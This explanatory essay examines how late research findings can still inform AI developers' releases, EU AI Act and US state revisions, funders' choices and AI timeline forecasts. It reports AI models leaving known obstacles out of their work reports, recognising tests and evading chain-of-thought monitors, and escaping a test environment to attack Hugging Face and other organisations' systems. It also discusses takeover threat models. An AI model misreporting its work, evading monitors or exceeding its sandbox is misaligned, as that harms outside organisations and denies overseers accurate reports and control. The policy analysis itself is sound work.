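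OpenAI learned about these problems in time to stop the release, so GPT-6.1 Astra isn't an example of a late finding. The July attack may still have influenced the decision, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen when models went beyond their assigned tasks. But OpenAI attributed the decision to GPT-6.1 Astra's own behavior, so the connection is uncertain.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In its system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, the company said that the two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it said they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The blogger thezvi quotes these results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

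The omissions resemble one of the problems that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still be better than the cancelled model, but cancelling that release didn't fully solve the problem in the next one.

OpenAI also found that the new models' safeguards were easier to bypass with prompts, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

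thezvi thought the similar alignment scores meant that OpenAI was losing ground, because newer models are harder to control and the tests probably become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, then developers learn less from testing it before release, and what they learn from real use becomes more important. But late studies that rely on the same kinds of tests become less reliable too.

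As of late November 2026, ordinary paying customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rates its abilities as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. According to Rojas, OpenAI tightened its safeguards against higher-risk cybersecurity requests at launch.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, than with the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber and said the rest of its approved security customers would get access over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to all those customers on the same day. The staged release lets OpenAI act on problems the first group finds before it gives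 more people access.

Developers also learn from customers who want cheaper or less restrictive models. Anthropic said that it designed Fable 5.1 in response to feedback about its predecessor's price, data retention and safeguards, and estimated that typical work would cost 25% less. Customers may ask for looser safeguards as well as better ones, so learning from them won't necessarily make a company more careful.

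### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists a first version from September 2023 and revisions in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) updated its page about the policy again that May. Anthropic revised the policy at least four times in 29 months, so a finding that came too late for one version had a good chance of reaching the company before the next.

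*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the earlier versions defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training of more powerful models if its models became more capable faster than it could meet its safety requirements.

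Version 3.0 removed this commitment. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which describes its plans for improving safety, and Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. The policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and wanted to strengthen what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company said it ended the commitment to pause because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

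The Anthropic employee who led the change pushed for it for about a year, then defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the post, Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee accepted that readers could easily have thought the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

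Critics thought this defence left out what Anthropic's staff had led people to expect. On LessWrong, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned what worked. The commenter didn't recall them saying that Anthropic would keep its commitments only if every other company made similar ones, and so saw the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one as a massive change.

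thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Others expected Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

The two sides disagree about what can justify changing a safety rule. A discovery that a safeguard doesn't work, or that a model is less dangerous than expected, is evidence about the danger the rule was meant to control. Competitors' behaviour affects the harms and benefits of a pause. If one company stops and a less careful one takes the lead, the pause might not make anyone safer.

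But people want a company to promise a pause because it may not want to stop later. Competition is a foreseeable reason not to stop, so a promise the company can drop because of competition offers little protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit was meant to avoid this problem, since a regulator would never have a reason to abandon it. Anthropic, however, came to regret its commitment and gave it up.

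The change could also make safety findings less valuable by making the developer less likely to act on them. As an invented example, if a developer would hold back a flawed model 80% of the time under a binding rule but 40% of the time without one, removing the rule would halve the value of a finding about such a flaw, whether it arrives early or late.

The new reports and outside reviews might partly make up for this. A regular report gives researchers an occasion to raise late findings, and a reviewer can ask why the company hasn't acted on an earlier warning. Anthropic can also still choose to pause. After Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that test versions of their models had accessed other organisations' systems, both companies said it would make sense to pace AI development, according to Bloomberg.

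### Companies that follow the leaders

A finding that comes too late for the leading developer may still reach its competitors in time. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap was slightly wider than when Epoch AI last measured it, in October 2025. Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

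If a study comes out a month after the leading model, an open-weight developer might have about three months to use the study before releasing a model of similar ability. Timing matters more for this developer because it can't recall a model after publishing the weights.

Suppose an open-weight developer faces the same risks and benefits as the company in the May example. There is a 50% chance that the finding applies to its model and a 50% chance that it acts on a finding that applies. The study is then worth

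0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5

before the developer publishes the weights. If the study arrives afterwards and can only help people build defences, it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.3. With four such developers, the study is worth 6 in total if it reaches them all before publication. That is as much as it would have been worth to the leading company before the May release.

If one developer published a dangerous model anyway, attackers could use it, and holding back the other three would prevent less harm. For some dangers, a study is useful only if it reaches every developer that is close to releasing such a model.

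Epoch AI's index shows when a follower's model is about as capable as an earlier one, but not whether it has the same flaws. A study of what attackers can do using a model with a certain level of programming skill may apply to models from several companies. But a flaw that comes from one company's training data may not appear in other companies' models, unless another developer trains its model on the first model's answers. OpenAI has reported attempts to copy its models in this way.

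The four-month gap also limits what a leading developer can achieve by waiting. If it holds back a model for six months to finish a study, an open-weight model with similar abilities may appear first. The study would still protect the developer's own users, but it might come too late to prevent the wider harm. This supports the deadline argument even when the leading developer has many more releases ahead.

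### Cases that never become public

Most of these decisions became public because something visibly went wrong or because a company chose to describe them. If a developer ignores a late finding and no obvious harm follows, outsiders may never hear about it. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o became widely known only after users discovered the flaw, and might otherwise have stayed inside the company.

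Outsiders therefore can't calculate uptake from these cases. If developers are known to have acted on ten late findings, their uptake is 83% if they received 12 and 10% if they received 100. Outsiders know about some of the findings that led to changes, but not how many other findings developers received.

The public cases also show more about correctable mistakes than about the value of late research. Users exposed the flaw in GPT-4o, and the models' actions revealed OpenAI's security problems, so late studies of those problems would probably have added little. The review by METR and Redwood Research is better evidence for late research, but it is a single case and the reviewers haven't confirmed the repairs.

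Outside reviewers could measure uptake by recording every serious finding a developer receives, including any it rejects, along with when it arrives and what the developer does about it. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside review of its Risk Reports. If reviewers followed up on earlier findings in each new report, they could see how often Anthropic acts on them and whether it responds differently to those that arrive after a release.

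## What legislators, enforcers and funders changed after their first decision

An AI developer can restrict a model within days, but a parliament may take years to change a law. Even so, a study that comes out after the vote on a law can still inform the decisions officials make later. Officials have made many such decisions since the vote on the European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far.

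EU legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, places duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due to take effect in August 2026.

### Codes and guidelines

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, but most of the practical detail is in a later code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies and other groups. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the EU published it on 10 July 2025, about 13 months after adopting the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. A finding from early 2025 about how to test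 models would have been too late for the Act but in time for the code.

The code is voluntary, so companies can follow the law in other ways. It should also be easier to revise than the Act. In 2026 legislators removed the European Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission, the EU's executive, still assesses whether a code is adequate.

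Late evidence can also influence guidelines. The Commission issued guidelines on the bans in February 2025, but those explaining which systems count as high-risk have taken longer. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission finished consulting on a draft in July 2026 and hadn't adopted a final version by 20 November. Under the draft, a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding a use in its terms while advertising the product for it. Evidence of how customers use such products could still affect the final wording.

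Lobbyists can reply to the same consultations as researchers. The Commission received 547 replies when it asked about the high-risk rules in the summer of 2025. Companies sent 150 and associations 93, while research institutes and universities sent 18 and academics writing for themselves sent 28. Researchers were a small minority, though these numbers don't show whose arguments persuaded officials.

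### The yearly review

The Act also has a review clause, *Article 112*, which requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses.

The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A new entry must fall within one of eight areas, such as employment or education, and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding a ban requires Parliament and the Council to pass a new law, so evidence for a ban usually takes longer to have an effect.

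The European Commission published the first review on 20 May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Officials had examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly drawn from media coverage. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% seemed relevant enough to the two lists to study more closely. The newest incidents were almost a year old when the report was published.

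Most member states that took part saw no need to change either list. They said it was too early to judge, since nobody was enforcing the bans yet and the high-risk duties hadn't begun. The Commission largely agreed and decided to keep monitoring several uses, including therapy chatbots, AI companions and debt collection. One member state had suggested banning AI systems meant to create or spread malware. The Commission thought existing law probably covered these systems, but decided to monitor them too.

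The member states had a reasonable argument, because it is hard to tell whether a rule works before anyone has to obey it. But the review then depends on the Act's timetable, so if the duties start later, evidence about how well they work arrives later too. The Commission also didn't say how much harm therapy chatbots, for example, would have to cause before it proposed a change.

The review found one likely gap. The Act banned AI systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour, but not systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These systems harm their victims without manipulating them, so the Commission concluded the existing bans didn't apply.

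### The Omnibus: a delay and two new bans

Two months later, the EU closed this gap with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the high-risk duties. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, it moved to 2 August 2028.

The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities they needed. New evidence about the dangers of AI does not explain it. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also publicly called for a two-year pause. The missing standards were a real problem, but they also gave these companies a good argument for delay, so it is hard to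 tell how much the lobbying mattered.

The Commission had proposed that the duties for recruitment and similar uses start six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Legislators instead fixed the start at 2 December 2027. Companies can now plan with more certainty, but the duties won't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

Some effects of the delay will be hard to reverse. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later date lets more systems qualify. If researchers find in 2028 that a recruitment tool launched in 2027 is unfair, they may be unable to use the Act's high-risk duties to get it fixed, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Products that change often may soon lose the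 exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Evidence played a larger part in the two new bans. The preamble says that "nudification" apps and similar systems had come into wide use since the EU adopted the Act. The European Parliament (2026) voted on amendments to the Omnibus in March, before the Commission's review, so the review probably didn't start the debate. Parliament voted on the final text in June, after the review had confirmed the gap.

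The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about two and a half years after the EU adopted the Act. Evidence about these apps gathered just after the 2024 vote would have come too late for the original list of bans, and people would have been harmed in the meantime. But it would still have been useful for the 2026 law.

Late findings can also help enforce the new bans. A company that offers a general image generator breaks the law if it lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use the generator to make the banned images. Those safeguards include correcting misuse that other people report, so if a researcher discovers in 2027 that rewording a request gets past a filter, the company may have to fix the filter. Its obligations depend partly on how it released the system, because a developer has less control over published copies.

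On the day the bans began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. It asked these questions under a separate law on online platforms. Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

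Another change shows how hard it can be to separate evidence from lobbying. The original Act required companies to make sure their staff knew enough about AI. Companies and others told the EU that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened small firms, and legislators softened it. The companies knew what the duty would involve, but they also stood to gain from a weaker one.

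### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can test a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

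The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one to developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release, and one to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data. If the answers aren't good enough, the Office can test the models itself.

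By then OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic had afterwards checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Legislators couldn't have known any of this in 2024, but the law they passed let enforcers act on it.

In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it sent more detailed questions in early November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She also said the companies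 themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions came almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face. That is fast for a regulator, but OpenAI had released at least six new models in the meantime.

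The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think the exemption includes accidents during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's argument that the exemption ends when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If a court disagreed, the evidence might be of little use to enforcers until legislators amended the Act.

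The Commission was still gathering information in late November and had announced no fines over the incidents. In an open letter to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament called for full enforcement of the Act. They wanted the EU to follow up the Commission's questions with tests of the models and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest rules rely on developers' claims about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. An office that can't do so will find it harder to act on an outside study that contradicts a company.

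As of December 2026, people with new evidence still have several chances to influence how the Act works.

| Decision still open | Date |
|---|---|
| Guidelines on which uses are high-risk | Draft consulted on; final version pending in late November |
| Next yearly review of the banned and high-risk lists | Due in 2026 |
| Guidelines on the new bans | Comments until 8 January 2027 |
| Template for assessing effects on fundamental rights | Comments until 15 January 2027 |
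| Review of the eight high-risk areas and the AI Office's powers | By 2 August 2028 |
| Review of the whole Act | By 2 August 2029 |
| Assessment of enforcement | By 2 August 2031 |

The choices in the first four rows are mostly small and due soon, while those in the last three are larger and years away. By 2029, a study of a current model may no longer be useful, but a study of how well developers report accidents may still be. The Commission can propose amendments before those dates, as it did with the Omnibus.

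### Four American states

US states have also changed their AI laws, in some cases before the rules took effect. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. The governor signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on a new version at a special session in August 2025, so they postponed the law to the end of June 2026 and later rewrote it. Businesses had objected to the cost throughout. Legislators had little experience of enforcement to learn from, so they had to rely mainly on predictions of what the original law would do.

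New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to a law California had just adopted. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Affected companies had lobbied against the bill, and no new finding about AI risk explains the lower fines. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

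California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published their report in June 2025, and legislators drew on it for a less strict bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Evidence that came too late for the first bill could therefore influence the second. The veto had other causes too, including strong opposition from technology companies.

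California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also review new evidence every year and recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Legislators can ignore the recommendations, but they will receive them on a known date.

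Illinois has scheduled audits to begin in 2028. Legislators have already decided that the audits will happen, but research published in 2027 could still help auditors choose what to check.

New York used California's law as a model. A study that changes the rules in one state may therefore also influence another that hasn't voted yet, though poorly designed rules can spread in the same way.

### Rules designed for revision

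A review date is only useful if someone has gathered evidence by then. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US health, safety and environmental programmes that both produced new knowledge and revised their rules in response, but found few.

Air pollution limits show that regular reviews can work. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main limits every five years. The agency set an annual limit for fine particles of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1997, then lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Health research that came too late for the 1997 decision could still influence the later ones. But the agency has often missed its five-year deadlines, so a legal duty to review a rule doesn't guarantee that the review will happen on time.

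The EU's AI Act also requires yearly reviews and makes developers report serious incidents. Virkkunen's remarks suggest that incident reporting doesn't yet give the Commission complete information, and the first yearly review relied mainly on news reports. But the reporting duties are new, and the next reviews should have more information to draw on.

Officials may find it easier to adjust an existing rule than to replace it, as in the climate simulations with path dependence. If so, they may not make up for long gaps between reviews by making large changes at each one. The EU's new bans, for example, fitted into an existing list, but rules for accidents during testing might require legislators to change which activities the Act covers.

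### When a demand for evidence becomes a reason to wait

In AI policy, as in climate policy, the prospect of better evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned about this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, noting that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argued that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study.

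AI developers control much of the relevant evidence. An outside researcher may need access to a model to show that it is dangerous, so a government that insists on proof before requiring access could wait indefinitely.

Casper and his co-authors want governments to start with rules that help people find and study risks, such as requirements to document models and report incidents. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) similarly argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it. On this view, weak evidence is a reason to pass certain rules soon, because those rules will produce better evidence.

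Some people still disagree about whether to pass stricter rules alongside reporting rules. Reporting rules are less burdensome than a ban, and regulators can drop them if they prove useless. But a government could collect reports for years and never act on them. Reports may also come too late to prevent harms that can't be undone, such as those from the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Legislators could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what they will do if the reports show a certain level of danger.

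The EU's record partly supports both views. Member states declined to change the lists because they had too little experience, which is the kind of reasoning Casper and his co-authors worry about. But the same review identified the nudification gap, and legislators closed it within months.

### When funders choose again

Legislators may wait years for another vote, but organisations that fund AI safety research usually choose again sooner, because each round of applications and each renewal is a new decision.

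Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, used late evidence when it renewed its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. In 2016, it gave the group $500,000 despite strong reservations about the group's research. A respected machine learning researcher later reviewed some of the group's new mathematical work very favourably. That review was one reason why the funder gave more than seven times as much in 2017, in a grant worth $3.75 million over three years.

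Funders also open new rounds on particular subjects. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Researchers had until 15 April to send a short first application. Evidence published in May that a neglected topic deserved money would have been too late for that round, but the funder could still have used it to plan the next one.

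Public funders can move at a similar pace. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds outside research, opened three funding programmes in less than ten months, and each gave it another chance to use what it had learned. The first, in October 2024, offered £4 million for research on making society safer as AI spreads. The second, in March 2025, offered £5 million, and the third, in July 2025, offered £15 million for work on keeping AI systems under control.

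The UK AI Security Institute's budget changes more slowly than its choice of projects. In June 2025, the UK government set departments' day-to-day budgets up to the spring of 2029, and it plans another spending review in 2027. A finding from late 2026 can therefore influence which projects the institute funds in 2027, but probably not its total budget until after that review. Politics also affects what the institute works on. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, and ministers' priorities explain that change at least as well as any new research does.

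Funders can act on late evidence more easily with money they haven't promised to anyone than with money they have committed for several years. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Such a commitment lets an organisation hire people and plan long projects, which it might not do if it had to reapply every year. But a study published in the second year may not affect the funder's decision until the fifth.

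A late finding loses more value when a funder makes decisions less often. Suppose the chance that a finding is still useful falls by 28% each year. A finding that just misses a decision then loses 28% of its value if the funder allocates all its money once a year, and 63% if it does so every three years. A funder can get some of the benefits of both schedules by making three-year grants and staggering them so that a third come up for renewal each year.

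An organisation with a long grant can often respond to new evidence sooner than its funder can. If the grant is for general support, staff can drop a project when the evidence shows that it won't work. If the grant pays for one specified study, they may need permission to change the study. People who produce late evidence may therefore do better to take it straight to the researchers than to wait until the grant is up for renewal.

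A finding is much less useful once the organisation it concerns has closed. The FTX Future Fund began making large grants in early 2022, including for AI safety, and its staff resigned that November when the cryptocurrency company behind it collapsed. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt collected his colleagues' guesses about AI timelines, closed in April 2024. New evidence that either organisation's work was valuable would come too late to renew its grants or restore its team. It could still persuade another funder to support some of the same people, but they may have moved on, and starting a new group usually takes longer than renewing an old one.

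Funders seldom explain why they refused an application or ended a grant, so outsiders can't tell how often late evidence changes their minds. The 2017 grant is unusual because Open Philanthropy published its reasons. If more funders published their reasons at each renewal, researchers could see which kinds of findings affect decisions and how long before a renewal those findings need to arrive.

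## Forecasts of how many decisions remain

Developers, legislators and funders can act on a late finding only if they have another decision to make. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the world within a year or two, while others expect it to take decades. The fewer decisions people can make before that transformation, the stronger the deadline argument is.

### What would end the series

The series of decisions ends when people can no longer revise them, which doesn't necessarily happen when a very capable AI system arrives. A company whose AI could do all its research might still be able to switch the system off, limit what it can access or delay training the next one. The company would lose those choices if the system could prevent a shutdown, or if governments and companies had come to depend on the system too much to remove it.

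thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes between the date when AI gains some ability and the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. thezvi expects people to lose this power gradually. The blog post, from November 2026, puts the chance that AI could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It treats passing the point of no return that year as realistic but unlikely.

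Most forecasts predict only when AI will reach certain abilities. A count of remaining decisions based on those dates may be too low, because people could keep control for years afterward, or permanently. It could also be too high, if people come to depend on weaker systems they can't remove before those dates.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its predictions every few months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)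 that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

Their next update changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this milestone only a 50% chance before 2029. In November, they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

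Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

METR also had doubts about this estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the measure covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder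 Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback but said that publishing the details could help other companies speed up too.

Toby Ord gave a much wider range in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. He defined transformative AI as AI that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He thought a wide range was the right response to lasting disagreement among well-informed people. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

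METR's findings are a reason to give more weight to the early part of Ord's range. But they cover one company over a short period, and METR wasn't confident in its conclusion that nothing major would hold progress back over the next 12 months. The findings also don't rule out a slowdown after that.

### Counting the decisions

Suppose a developer releases a major model every three months and a legislature amends its AI law every three years. Counting from December 2026, and assuming that people lose the power to revise when the forecast AI arrives, they have roughly this many decisions left:

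| Power to revise ends | Releases left | Amendments left |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| March 2029 (the early end of Ord's range) | 9 | 0 or 1 |
| End of 2030 | 16 | 1 or 2 |
| Mid-2038 (Ord's median) | 46 | 3 or 4 |

If the power to revise ends in March 2029, the developer has nine more chances to use a finding, but the legislature has one at most. A study can therefore reasonably be called too late for legislators but not for developers, even when both believe the same forecast. Officials also issue guidelines and investigate companies between amendments, so they may still be able to use a finding after the last chance to change the law.

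The forecast also matters less to the developer than the number of releases suggests. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of still applying from one decision to the next. If it just misses a release, it loses 30% of its value when four more releases follow and 20% when 46 follow. The extra releases add little because the finding will probably go out of date before most of them. A finding that just misses a vote in the legislature loses all its value if no amendments remain, 56% if one remains and 34% if three remain.

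Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and Ord warned against planning around a single date. As an example, he used Kokotajlo's forecast at the time of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, but the chance of arrival was 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later.

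If Congress passes one major AI law per presidential term, then on those odds a study that missed this term's law had a 72% chance of reaching the next term before such AI arrived, and a 37% chance of reaching the term after that. Someone who planned only for 2030 would ignore both the substantial chance that no further law would come in time and the larger chance of two or more. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier, so both percentages would now be lower.

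Ord also criticised two ways officials might respond to this uncertainty. One is to choose whichever plausible date suits them. He compared this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until the events are under way.

### Projects that take years

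Ord estimated that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Even if the book would be useless once transformative AI arrived, that chance lowers its expected value by only about a fifth.

The better choice depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose a book would be worth 10 if it came out in time and nothing if it came out too late, while a project that takes a few months would be worth 5. With a one-in-five chance of being too late, the book has an expected value of 8 and is the better choice. If the chance is four in five, as someone with a much shorter forecast might think, the book's expected value is 2 and the shorter project is better.

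Ord had hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his earlier book about existential risk, because he thought human-level AI might be too close. He finished it in time, and people working on these risks have told him it inspired them. But one success doesn't show that the odds were good, since any bet on having enough time will look wise as long as human-level AI hasn't arrived.

Ord noted another reason to prefer quick work, besides the risk of finishing too late. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so direct work done now can have more effect. He thought this sometimes mattered more than the risk of being late. Even so, he guessed that when a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than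 the second best.

### Which future to prepare for

In their January 2026 research note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They considered each scenario's leverage, meaning how much good someone's work would do if that scenario came true, and left aside how likely each scenario was.

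The leverage of work to prevent an AI takeover depends on how much the work reduces the risk and how good the future would be without a takeover. Taylor estimated that this future would be 29% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimated 54%. One reason was that a small group would be more likely to seize power if AI advanced very quickly. Both rated the 2045 future lower than the 2035 one, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

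On these estimates, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. MacAskill and Taylor found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario, because fewer governments and other organisations would have had time to respond to it.

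MacAskill and Taylor thought funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. Money is hard to spend well at short notice, since it takes time to start organisations and train researchers. Funders with more time may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommended planning for longer timelines, such as 2045, for people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups.

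They presented the note as rough research and several of its inputs as guesses, and admitted that estimates made on another day could have changed which scenario had the best future. Their advice also has to be combined with a forecast. A funder who thinks the 2027 scenario is three times as likely as the 2035 one should prepare for 2035 only if the money would do more than three times as much good there. The November forecasts could therefore change what funders should do even if every leverage estimate stays the same.

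### Leaving unfinished work to AI

Vladimir_Nesov argued that unfinished human research can help people direct AI systems that do research, and this argument holds even if timelines are short. Without that human research, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement. Vladimir_Nesov thought this mattered most for theoretical subjects such as decision theory, and less for methods of inspecting or controlling AI models, which might become useful soon anyway.

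Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines made such work about ten times less useful because of its opportunity cost, and added that a mistaken theory could even do harm if AI researchers adopted it.

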